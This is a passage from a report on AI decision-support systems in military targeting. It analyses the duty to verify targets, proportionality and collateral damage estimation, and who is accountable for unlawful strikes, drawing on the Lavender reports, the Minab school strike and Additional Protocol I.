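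About three-quarters of the alerts in this example are false, but a false alert leads to an hour of extra work rather than a civilian's death. Using AI to look for reasons not to strike is therefore safer than using it to find more people to strike, even if the software is no more accurate. The software would still miss two wrong targets, and staff might check the 933 unflagged files less carefully than they would without it.

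Such a check also needs access to the relevant information. The analyst's remark from 2019 would have been ideal evidence, but it was in a tool that was not connected to the target database. A program that read only the database would have found a military site with a consistent record. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hope linked systems and automated comparisons with services such as Google Maps will reduce errors, and the Pentagon introduced an AI effort along these lines in June 2026. Civilian maps also have gaps, and may not show a clinic that opened last month in somebody's house.

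People also have to act on the software's warnings. The civilian-harm teams that the Pentagon cut were the obvious users of this software, since they helped compile no-strike lists and suggested smaller weapons where many civilians lived nearby. If CNN's sources are right, the platform warned commanders about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and they went ahead anyway. A rule that keeps a flagged target off the strike list until a named person has checked it might have helped. A better detector would not have helped if commanders had gone ahead despite its alerts too.

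Public evidence that AI has prevented civilian deaths is very thin. Palantir's tools and the Pentagon's June project are both recent, and there is no published count of the strikes either has stopped. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Central Command held a symposium in October on reducing civilian harm, which is a sign of interest but not of results.

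Prevented deaths are hard to count because a strike that never happens leaves no casualties to investigate. An armed force could instead test the software in an exercise. It could falsely label some files on schools and clinics as military sites, mix them into a list of real targets, and have one team review the list with the software and another without it. Comparing how many of the mislabeled files each team approved would show whether the software helped reviewers catch such mistakes, and not just work faster.

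## Distinction and the duty to verify: can a score justify an attack?

Software can reduce the overall number of mistaken strikes and still be a poor basis for a particular strike. The law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately, so a commander who kills a civilian cannot justify the strike by saying that the system is usually right. The commander needs good grounds for believing that this person or object is a lawful target, and must do whatever checking is feasible before attacking. A score can contribute to those grounds but will rarely be enough on its own.

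### The rules and the states they bind

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Israel are not parties.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 48 | Forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against military objectives |
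| 51(3) | Civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" |
| 52(2) | An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian |
| 52(3) | In case of doubt, forces must presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not contributing to military action |
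| 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective |

States outside the Protocol must still follow customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as legal duties. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the United States and Israel both accept Article 52(2) as an accurate statement of customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be customary law too, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

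The rules on doubt are more contested. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual quoted them but denied that customary international law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The Lieber Institute's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* quotes one of the manual's reasons, that fighters might exploit such a presumption and so put civilians in more danger.

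In 2023 the Pentagon changed its position to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The change may make little difference in practice because, as Lawfare points out, the Army already applied the presumption for operational and policy reasons. The new text does not specify how strongly the information must indicate a military objective. Israel holds that the presumption about objects applies only if the commander considers the doubt significant, not if there is merely a slight chance of a mistake.

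### Members of armed groups and civilians who take part

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and their uniforms normally show it. The ICRC's *Civilian person* defines civilians in a war against an armed group as everyone who belongs to neither a state's armed forces nor an organised armed group. Who counts as a civilian therefore depends largely on what it means to belong to such a group.

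ICRC guidance counts people as members of an armed group only if they have a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. A man who regularly fires rockets for the group has such a role, and so does the commander who plans the attacks. The other side may attack them at any time, even while they are asleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The group's accountants, recruiters and cooks remain civilians. The United States uses a broader test, under which belonging to the group can be enough to make someone a lawful target, whatever their role.

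Other people lose their protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities. On the ICRC's test, the act must be likely to cause military harm or to harm protected people or objects, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Laying a mine meets this test, but selling food to the men who lay it does not. People who take a direct part lose protection only while preparing for a specific attack, carrying it out, and travelling to and from it. A farmer who fights one night is protected again once he is back in his fields, unless he fights so regularly that it has become his role.

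Software applies whichever definition its developers give it. In its 2024 report on challenges to the law, the ICRC complained that states too easily treat civilians as direct participants. It warned that using algorithms trained on overly permissive rules would get civilians killed faster and on a larger scale.

### What a pattern of behaviour can show

Wolf distinguishes two kinds of feature that software can look for. A legally determinative feature, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, makes someone a lawful target. A proxy feature only tends to accompany such a fact. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of an army, not because of their clothes. It is a very good proxy, since regular armies make their soldiers wear it and try to stop anyone else from doing so.

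The signs that Lavender reportedly used, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, are much weaker. Several weak signs together can still be strong evidence, but one missing fact can overturn a high score. In an example of Wolf's, a person with nine suspicious features has a 90 per cent probability of being a fighter, but this falls to 0.1 per cent if the person is also a woman, because the group has almost no female fighters.

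Patterns of contact are particularly poor evidence of a person's function. A man who phones three fighters every day may be their commander, their doctor or their brother. A pattern of acts is better evidence. Suppose a man's phone was near the site of each of six rocket launches in the hour before the launch. If any resident has a one-in-ten chance of being near a given launch, and the six occasions are independent, only one resident in a million would be near all six by chance. But a region of a million adults would probably contain at least one such person, and the occasions are not independent for somebody who works beside the launch site. Video of the man loading the launcher would show direct participation in hostilities, and several such videos would show a continuous combat function.

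### Attacking people for what they are predicted to do

Article 51(3) concerns what a civilian is doing, so a forecast that he will fight does not make him a target. A man with a 90 per cent chance of joining an armed group next month is still a civilian now. But if he is loading a rocket for a specific attack, his opponents need not wait for the launch, because the preparation counts as taking part in hostilities.

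A prediction can help make a building a lawful target before anyone has used it for war, but it cannot do so for a civilian. An object's "purpose" in Article 52(2) means its intended future use, so an empty hotel can become a military objective if the enemy plans to put a headquarters there. The commander needs evidence of that plan, since almost any building could serve as a headquarters.

The word "prediction" can confuse readers here because statisticians also use it for estimates of present facts, such as whether a man is a fighter now. The law allows commanders to infer that status from evidence. Schmitt writes that Lavender has no predictive function because it does not anticipate who might join an armed group. Even if he is right, the system may still have been estimating who had already joined, as the reported scores suggest. Such a score can be criticized as inaccurate, but not as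 punishment in advance.

The law allows predictions a larger role in detention than in attacks. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern certain foreign civilians on its territory if its security makes this absolutely necessary, which involves judging the danger they pose. In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a Harvard Law School paper, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) cite reports that Israel used algorithms to search social media for possible attackers and relied on the results in detention decisions. Wrongful detention is a serious harm, but the convention entitles the detainee to a review at least twice a year, and a state can release someone it wrongly detained.

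### The reasonable commander and the missing percentage

The legality of an attack depends on what its commander could reasonably have concluded at the time, not on what investigators discover later. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive harm to civilians. Lawyers assess a target's status from the same viewpoint. Schmitt's formula is "reasonable grounds to believe" that the target is lawful.

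A commander cannot benefit from failing to look for information about a target. In a passage that Wolf quotes, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

None of these rules contains a percentage. To see whether one could, suppose software gives a man a score of 70, and thorough testing has shown that exactly 70 of every 100 people with this score are fighters. He is asleep at home, and an analyst could check his status tomorrow without losing track of him. A 30 per cent chance that he is a civilian is a doubt in any ordinary sense of the word, and bombing him tonight would also breach the duty to verify.

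Now suppose his score is 95. Some commanders would call that reasonable grounds if there were nothing more to find out. But the man is still asleep and the analyst could check him tomorrow, so the duty to verify still applies. If the law set the limit at 95 per cent, an army could stop checking as soon as a score reached it.

The same limit would be too strict for a sentry who sees someone running at a checkpoint with what looks like a rocket launcher. The sentry may be only 70 per cent sure, but with two seconds to decide and people behind the barrier who could die, firing may well be reasonable. The two cases differ in the time available, the danger of waiting and the checks that are still possible, and a single percentage cannot reflect all of these.

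A percentage also does not show how much evidence supports it. A score of 95 could come from three weeks of video of a man, or only from his address in a street where 95 per cent of men are fighters. Both scores may be accurate, but one more fact, such as the man's job, could easily overturn the score based on his address.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) argues that AI is making the law more quantitative, because programmers have to turn open-ended legal standards into precise parameters. This could make decisions more consistent. However, a unit that sets its software's threshold score to 80 is deciding how much doubt is acceptable, and states have never agreed on that.

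### What counts as feasible verification

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a civilian could become the target, because armed forces can make a fatal mistake long before anyone looks at an individual target.

| Stage | What the army decides | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which class of people or objects it may attack | Including civil defence workers |
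| Choice of method | Whether people, software or both will sort them | Picking a fast method with more errors |
| Choice of features | Which signs count, and how many are enough | Relying on frequent changes of phone |
| Classification | Whether this person shows those signs | Accepting faulty data about him |
| Identification and location | Whether this is the right person or place | Following a phone that someone else is carrying |

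The Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed in 1999 because the attackers mistook it for a different building, not because they thought an embassy was a lawful target. Wolf points out that if the duty to verify covered only the choice of targets, attackers could choose a target carefully, then search for it carelessly and bomb the wrong building, all without breaking the rule.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a check is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages. Suppose a more complex set of features would halve the number of people the software wrongly flags but delay its use. If 20 of every 100 flagged people are civilians, the change would spare ten of them. If one in 100 is a civilian, it would spare one person in every 200 flagged. The law might require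 the delay in the first case but not in the second.

This reading gives armies considerable freedom, since they estimate the military burden themselves. They can also affect what is feasible by deciding which staff to keep, as the Pentagon did when it cut its civilian-harm teams. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. A state that has cut such staff may later say that it had nobody to check a target. The committee's view that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system weakens that defence.

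### What a second source adds

In a hypothetical group of 100 men with a score of 70, 70 are fighters and 30 are civilians. Analysts check all of them against an independent source, such as captured membership records. The check correctly identifies 80 per cent of the fighters but misidentifies 10 per cent of the civilians as fighters.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
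| Confirmed | 56 | 3 | 95% |
| Not confirmed | 14 | 27 | 34% |

A confirmation raises the probability from 70 to 95 per cent, and a failure to confirm lowers it to 34 per cent. The lower figure is a reason not to attack, which would spare 27 of the 30 civilians but also leave 14 fighters alone, at least until the army learns more about them. If the second source draws on the same phone data as the score, it adds little or nothing, as in the earlier example of the camera at the crossroads.

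The law does not require two sources for every target. A crew that can see a tank firing at it, for example, needs no second report. Schmitt notes that American practice sometimes requires several independent sources. When the target is a man at home, whose status nobody can see, a second source is often the only real check.

Human review helps only if the reviewer uses information the software did not use. Reviewers reportedly checked that Lavender targets were male, which added a new fact but could catch only women the software had flagged. If all 30 civilians in the example are men, the check removes none of them. The reviewer can also look through the underlying data and ask whether the result seems plausible. Wolf thinks the value of this depends on the time allowed, the reviewer's training and how understandable the system is.

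### Whether AI output can count as verification

The argument that a score cannot justify an attack starts from Article 57, which places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide upon an attack. In the legal sense, only people plan or decide upon attacks, so a person must be responsible for the verification. Schmitt, who defends the Israeli systems, also accepts this.

The next premise is that verifying a claim means checking it against something other than the claim itself. If software nominates a man as a fighter, its score is the claim, and rereading the score does not test it. This is enough to show that a reviewer who looks only at the score has not met the duty to verify.

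The argument would exclude all AI output only if an officer could never tell what the output rests on, and so could never know whether it is independent of the original suspicion. That is true of some systems but not all. If an informant reports a launcher in an orchard and software finds it in a new satellite photograph, the officer can look at the photograph. The argument therefore shows that a system cannot verify its own nominations, but it does not rule out using one to help verify nominations from another source.

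Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems play a growing part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. They reject the idea that the systems are harmless because they only assist people. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, add that speeding up the process encourages reliance on unverified outputs. An officer with 200 nominations to review may treat each one as already verified because there is no time to check them.

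Schmitt comes close to the opposite conclusion. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. But more information arrives than people can sort, so staff can miss something that shows the target is civilian. A system that brings all the information together reduces that risk. He therefore considers it at least arguable that failing to use such a system would in some circumstances breach the duty to take precautions. The committee's remark about using available technical means supports him, and Wolf agrees that AI need not produce more false positives than people do.

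It is hard to know whether the system is more reliable. Schmitt acknowledges that the benefit depends on the system's accuracy, and that he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses it. An army has to measure the system's error rate before it can make the comparison, which is why Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution. A system that is excellent at finding every report about a building may also be poor at telling who is a fighter.

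Schmitt's argument is persuasive for software that searches for everything known about an existing target. But Article 57 is about checking targets, so it cannot oblige an army to use software that finds more of them.

Schmitt also objects that criticism of 20-second reviews ignores the other steps before a strike. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) reports that Israeli experts similarly place the systems at the "very preliminary stages" of approving a target. This is a good reply if somebody later examines the man's status using other evidence, but if the later steps cover only which bomb to use and how many civilians it may kill, the 20-second review was the only check of his status.

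### Harvard's cognitive agency framework

Lewis and Sweeney argue that a state can act only through people, so only people can carry out its obligations under the law of armed conflict. To do this, those people must exercise what the paper calls cognitive agency, a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". Conscientious means being aware of the obligation, and intentional means trying in good faith to fulfil it. They must also ensure that somebody or something performs each mental task the obligation involves to a sufficient standard. Software may perform some of these tasks if the law permits it, but a human who rubber-stamps the output is not exercising cognitive agency.

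To verify a target, an officer has to understand what would make the person lawful to attack, gather information about them, and judge how reliable it is. The officer then has to decide whether any doubt remains, think of further feasible checks, and call off the attack if they do not resolve the doubt. Software can gather the information faster than any officer, but a score alone does not help with the other tasks.

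Lewis and Wiheba (2026) apply the framework to relief work in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*. In one of their examples, a facial-recognition program at an aid point reports a match, no match or an uncertain result. Officials must establish whether the result would only prompt further review or would in practice determine who gets food. The same test is useful for a face match on a target list.

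Lewis and Sweeney acknowledge that cognitive agency is not an established legal term. They found no state that says a machine can carry out its obligations, but concede that this silence does not prove their theory. They also address the objection that AI may perform some tasks better than people. They answer that performing a task well is different from being responsible for fulfilling the obligation.

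A harder problem is that the framework does not define a "sufficient standard". An officer may know the law, want to obey it and still trust a bad score. That officer is conscientious and intentional, so whether the verification was good enough depends on the standard. The framework rules out thoughtless approval, but judging an officer who carefully relies on poor software still requires asking what a reasonable commander would have done.

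It may also expect too much of people. Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, makes a similar criticism of the law in general. Lewis and Sweeney themselves mention that lack of sleep, loud noise and the threat of death affect soldiers' thinking. An exhausted officer may be unable to perform the tasks properly even with all the evidence on the screen, and removing the software would not help.

### Lawful mistakes and failures to verify

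Killing a civilian by mistake does not always breach these rules. Suppose an officer has a score of 95, a recent photograph and an independent report that a man commands a rocket unit. There is no time for another check before the man leaves to launch an attack. The officer orders the strike, and it later emerges that the informant lied and the photograph showed the man's cousin. If the officer had no reason to suspect either error, the mistake was probably lawful.

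Another officer has the same score and a day to spare, but orders the strike without looking at anything else. This officer has failed to verify the target, even if the man turns out to be a fighter, because Article 57 concerns what the officer did before the attack.

Errors across a whole list are harder to excuse as honest mistakes. If an army knows that 10 per cent of the names are wrong and attacks 1,000 people without further checks, it knows that about 100 of them will be civilians, even if it does not know which ones. Wolf considers that if the rate of false positives is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct it, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits. Even a lower error rate, if known, makes further checks more valuable and therefore harder to dismiss as not feasible. Lewis and Sweeney cite scholars who argue that commanders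 should consider their forces' previous mistakes when they assess the expected harm to civilians, and the same reasoning applies to verification.

By this test, the strike on the school in Minab looks more like a failure to verify than a lawful mistake. The building could not move, and public sources showed that it was a school. The United States would have to explain why nobody could feasibly have checked those sources before the attack.

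## Proportionality: what can be calculated and what has to be weighed

A commander who has verified that a building is a rocket store may still have to leave it alone, because bombing it could kill the family next door and the rule of proportionality limits such harm. Software can help a great deal in estimating how many civilians a strike would kill, but much less in deciding whether that number is too high, because that depends on what the strike would achieve and how much that is worth.

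### The rule and its terms

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This harm includes deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects and any combination of these. Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if they expect excessive harm.

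Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) conclude in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* that state practice has made the rule customary law in wars between states and in wars involving armed groups. It therefore binds the United States and Israel too. They also record that France voted against Article 51 when states negotiated the Protocol, arguing that the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper defence against an invader.

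The wording of the proportionality rule leaves a lot open. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* summarises a 2016 meeting where about 20 military, government and academic experts discussed the rule term by term. "Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the commander could reasonably foresee before the attack. A "concrete" advantage is real and tangible, not merely hoped for. The experts disagreed about "direct". One wanted the advantage to follow from the attack in a single causal step, but several others thought this would misrepresent how armed forces plan. They generally agreed that lowering the morale of enemy civilians does not count as a military advantage.

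Likelihood matters as well. Some of the experts said that a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is in the building increases the anticipated advantage, but by less than if his presence were certain.

Nobody has defined "excessive", and military manuals mostly give easy examples, such as an air strike on an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing beside it (proportionate) or the bombardment of a village because of a single sniper (disproportionate). In harder cases, the test is again what a reasonable commander would judge. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive, so an attack can break the rule without being a crime under that statute.

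### How planners estimate the harm

The US method is called collateral damage estimation. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009) set out the method and the rules for no-strike lists, though later versions have replaced it. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) lists student materials, including a casualty estimation worksheet and tables of collateral effects radii, which show how far from the aim point a weapon may cause unintended harm.

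In a simplified form, the expected number of civilian deaths is

E = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

with one term for each building near the target. Here n is the number of civilians likely to be inside, and p is the chance that the strike kills each of them, which depends on the bomb, the distance and the walls.

Suppose a rocket store stands between a house and a workshop. The house holds four people by day and ten at night, and the workshop holds eight by day and nobody at night. A large bomb would have a 50 per cent chance of killing each person in the house and a 25 per cent chance of killing each person in the workshop. A small bomb would have a 20 per cent chance of killing each person in the house and would not affect the workshop.

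| Expected deaths | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 4 | 5 |
| Small bomb | 0.8 | 2 |

If the estimate is above a set number, the decision goes to a higher commander.

AI can probably improve the estimate of n the most. Planners often rely on typical occupancy figures for a kind of building at a given hour, which will be wrong if two displaced families have moved in. Software that counts people entering and leaving on drone video might show 20 people in the house at night, which would raise the estimate for the large bomb from five deaths to ten. It might also show an hour when everyone is out. But such a count misses anyone who never goes outside, and a count of phones misses small children. Software can also help estimate p, for example by recognising from images what a building is made of.

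It is hard to say how accurate the estimates are. Defense Daily quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying it was not practical to develop statistics isolating how much a particular tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis of CNA strongly disagreed, saying the Pentagon needed such statistics because predicted and actual harm differed. Lewis has the better argument, because a force that records both its estimates and the results can at least learn whether its estimates are usually too low, even if it cannot isolate the effect of one tool.

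### Can software work out what is excessive?

A programmer who wanted to automate the whole judgement would need an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian lives. The program could then approve a strike whenever

w × A > E

where A is a score for the advantage and w is the number of civilian deaths that one point of advantage can justify. The arithmetic is trivial, but the law does not supply w, and states have never agreed on one. The program could instead learn w from past strikes. It would then reproduce what commanders have approved, including any strikes that were unlawful.

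A is no easier to determine, because a target's value can drop sharply within days. For example, a strike on a bridge might be proportionate on Monday but not on Friday, even if it would probably kill six civilians in a house beneath the bridge on either day. On Monday an enemy brigade is about to cross the bridge to attack a surrounded garrison, and there is no other crossing nearby. The strike might save the garrison, and many commanders would consider it proportionate. By Friday the garrison has escaped, and the only military traffic is a few supply lorries, which could use a ford ten minutes away. It is hard to see how any reasonable commander could accept six deaths to delay them by ten minutes.

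Defenders of decision support can reply that nobody needs to automate this judgement, because software need only supply the inputs. It can locate the brigade, find the ford and count the lorries, and the commander then decides. The experts at the 2016 meeting likewise regarded collateral damage estimation as a statistical aid for one side of the comparison. French doctrine from CICDE (2014), the armed forces' joint doctrine centre, also describes the estimate as helping the person who weighs the risk against the advantage.

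This reply is mostly right, though calculation can sometimes settle more than it implies. If both bombs in the earlier example would certainly destroy the rocket store, the planner can tell that the small bomb by day is the best choice without putting a value on the store. Choosing the less harmful way to get the same result is one of the precautions the law requires. But if the small bomb had only a 60 per cent chance of destroying the store, against 95 per cent for the large one, the planner would have to decide whether the better chance was worth 3.2 more expected deaths.

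The inputs can also contain judgements. An estimate of six deaths may mean that six people are almost certain to die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people in a hall that is usually empty. The averages are the same, but a commander might accept one risk and refuse the other, and cannot make that choice if the screen shows only "6".

Human judgement is not very consistent either. One of the experts described an attack that would kill the Islamic State leader al-Baghdadi, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and thought there was no clear answer on whether it would be proportionate. Most of the others thought the law could still work if it left commanders some margin. In a separate discussion, some experts said that different armed forces had given them radically different answers to the same hypothetical scenario. This disagreement is a reason not to let a program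 impose one answer, but it also means that a human will not necessarily decide well.

### Why a limit on deaths is not an assessment

Some armed forces set a non-combatant casualty cut-off value in advance. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes it as the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. On either day, the commander on the spot could approve the bridge strike if the limit were ten, but would have to refer it to a higher commander if the limit were five. The limit determines who decides, but someone still has to compare the six expected deaths with what the strike would achieve.

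According to Gisel, the experts mentioned three advantages of going to a higher commander: better information, more legal advisers and greater distance from the fighting. A team that has spent weeks tracking a man may want to strike because of the effort, and a general who wasn't involved is less likely to feel that pressure. The arrangement can also fail. In some coalitions, a partner without such a limit has carried out missions for which another partner would have needed higher approval.

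Some of the experts thought these limits were stricter than the law, because commanders must refer even clearly proportionate strikes to their superiors if they exceed the limit. That is true only if commanders also assess the strikes below the limit. If they treat the number as an allowance, the limit is weaker than the law, because it permits strikes like the one on Friday. The reported Israeli limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant would have this fault if nobody weighed each strike separately. The IDF deny that this was the case.

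### Whether counting narrows judgement

Dorsey makes a broader criticism in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), tracing a habit of quantification from the Vietnam War to present-day AI. In Vietnam, the US military used a computerised system to score how far the government controlled each hamlet. The scores were based on subjective and manipulated reports and missed much of what was happening on the ground. Casualty estimates and cut-off values came later. Dorsey argues that AI now extends the same habit, faster and on a larger scale.

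People may come to treat whatever is easy to count as all that matters. Deaths are easier to count than trauma, displacement or the loss of a livelihood, so a commander who receives an estimate of deaths may forget the rest. In the 2025 paper, Dorsey adds the problem of anchoring, in which the first number someone sees influences their later judgement. If the screen shows six expected deaths and a pilot then reports a bus near the bridge, the commander may raise the estimate only slightly, even though the bus could hold 40 people.

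Many of the experts in 2016 were more favourable to numbers and other formal aids. They described tables that rank harm and advantage as low, medium or high, so that high harm for a low advantage immediately counts as excessive. One expert warned that commanders may only check that every box on a checklist is ticked, but most thought checklists were worth that risk. A commander without an estimate can still anchor on something, such as the previous strike or anger about yesterday's losses, and nobody can inspect that afterwards. A written estimate lets others ask why the commander expected six deaths when 30 people died.

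Vietnam is stronger evidence of the dangers of bad data and pressure to report progress than of a problem with counting itself. It is plausible that commanders anchor on an initial estimate, but Dorsey presents this as a risk, not a measured effect. Researchers could measure it by giving officers the same strike scenario with different initial estimates, followed by the same correction. The objection that calculation narrows what counts as harm is more serious, because comparing estimated deaths with actual deaths will never reveal kinds of harm that neither figure includes.

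### One strike or a whole campaign

If software lets a force make many more strikes, each may look proportionate while the total harm becomes very large. When they joined the Protocol, several states declared that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, not by isolated parts of it. This makes sense for operations such as the Allied bombing around Calais in 1944, which achieved little locally but misled Germany about where the invasion would come. The experts agreed that such an attack must be an operation with defined limits. Some warned against counting victory itself as the advantage, because victory would seem to outweigh any harm.

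The ICRC has argued that military advantage and expected civilian harm must be assessed on the same scale. Suppose a force plans 200 strikes on a network of rocket crews, each expected to kill four civilians. It can compare each strike's own contribution with four deaths, or the destruction of the whole network with 800 deaths. It cannot weigh the end of the rocket threat against four deaths for every strike, because that would count the same advantage 200 times. This mistake is easy to make when a system presents targets one at a time, because the commander sees the harm from one strike while thinking about the whole operation.

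It is less clear whether many strikes can be unlawful together if none is unlawful alone. In the *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might breach the law through their cumulative effect. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing called this a progressive statement of the law, but said that an accumulation of lawful attacks does not in itself amount to a crime. That is compatible with the tribunal's statement, which concerned doubtful attacks rather than lawful ones. A force that uses software to produce hundreds of borderline strikes is in the situation the tribunal described.

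Earlier strikes also affect how a commander should assess the next one. If 100 strikes were each expected to kill four people but killed 600 in total, the commander can no longer reasonably expect four deaths from the next. The advantage may shrink too, because killing another junior fighter achieves little if the group replaces its losses within days.

### Water, power and hospitals

The equation for expected deaths covers only people near the explosion. The experts considered a power station on the edge of a city that supplies an enemy command post as well as homes, hospitals and a water treatment plant. If the station is empty at night, a blast then would kill nobody. But suppose that 20 patients in one hospital depend on ventilators, its generator has fuel for a week and repairs to the station will take ten days. If there is a 30 per cent chance that no more fuel will arrive, and all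 20 patients would die without it, the expected number of deaths is six, the same as for the strike on the bridge.

The experts generally agreed that the effects on the hospital and on drinking water count if the commander can foresee them. They disagreed about heating, which can be a matter of survival in a cold winter. Some effects are too remote to count, and one expert gave the example of a ship sunk in the Strait of Hormuz, which might raise the price of oil, force poor countries to cut bread subsidies and so lead to deaths from malnutrition. Most of the experts also denied that an attacker may give less weight to harm because somebody will probably repair the damage, since the attacker might fail to take the area or might change its mind.

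Commanders can foresee more of an attack's effects as experience accumulates. After the Gulf War of 1990–91 had shown what long power cuts do to civilians, attackers could no longer treat such effects as hypothetical. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition targeted switching stations, which are easier to repair than power stations.

Geairon (2026) argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that AI could make the effects of a strike on a power grid much easier to foresee. Electricity companies already use AI to model how a failure spreads through a grid. A similar model could estimate which districts a strike would leave without power, for how long, and how this would affect water pumps and hospitals. The law would stay the same, but a commander with such a forecast could no longer treat the consequences as unknowable.

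The forecast would still depend on what is in the data. Geairon points out that datasets often miss improvised repairs, alternative networks and the informal routes by which aid reaches people. They also miss much of what a school does for a neighbourhood, such as serving as a shelter. If a clinic runs on a cable from a neighbour's generator, the model may show no harm there. Gisel reports a warning that commanders must not ignore harm they expect just because they cannot estimate it precisely. Planners could therefore list, next to the model's estimate, the likely effects it leaves out, so that the commander doesn't mistake a missing figure for a zero.

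## Who is accountable when advice from a system contributes to an unlawful strike

If a strike breaks these rules, the state whose forces carried it out is responsible under international law, whether the error began with a person or in software. Convicting an individual is much harder, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and each person involved may have known only part of the facts. The inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab has been further hindered because the government under suspicion holds the records of who knew what.

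### Five kinds of accountability

| Who answers | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Any violation by its armed forces | The injured state, or a court that both accept |
| The person who attacks | A war crime, committed with the required intent or knowledge | A criminal court or court martial |
| The commander | Subordinates' crimes that the commander failed to prevent or punish | A criminal court or court martial |
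| The supplier | A defective product, a broken contract or help with a crime | The customer or a court |
| The government | Its policies, its spending and what it discloses | Parliament and the public |

Armed forces are organs of the state, so international law treats their conduct as the state's own. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* applies this rule to the war against Iran and treats a violation by American forces as an "internationally wrongful act" of the United States. The state then owes reparation, which can include compensation, even if nobody has identified a guilty officer. The state is responsible even when a contractor wrote the software, because the state chose to use it. In practice, a state can often avoid a judgment by refusing to accept an international court's jurisdiction.

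Criminal liability depends on the accused's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who bombs a clinic in the honest belief that it is an ammunition depot means to hit the building but not to attack a clinic, so the mistake can rule out guilt under the statute even if it was careless. The strike may still have breached the duty to verify, but as Rona points out in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime.

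Corn (2024) writes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines crimes in the decision to attack by what the attacker did. The number of deaths therefore does not determine criminal responsibility either.

Article 28 makes military commanders liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or have them investigated. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If the officer who bombed the clinic made an honest mistake, there may be no crime that the general could have prevented.

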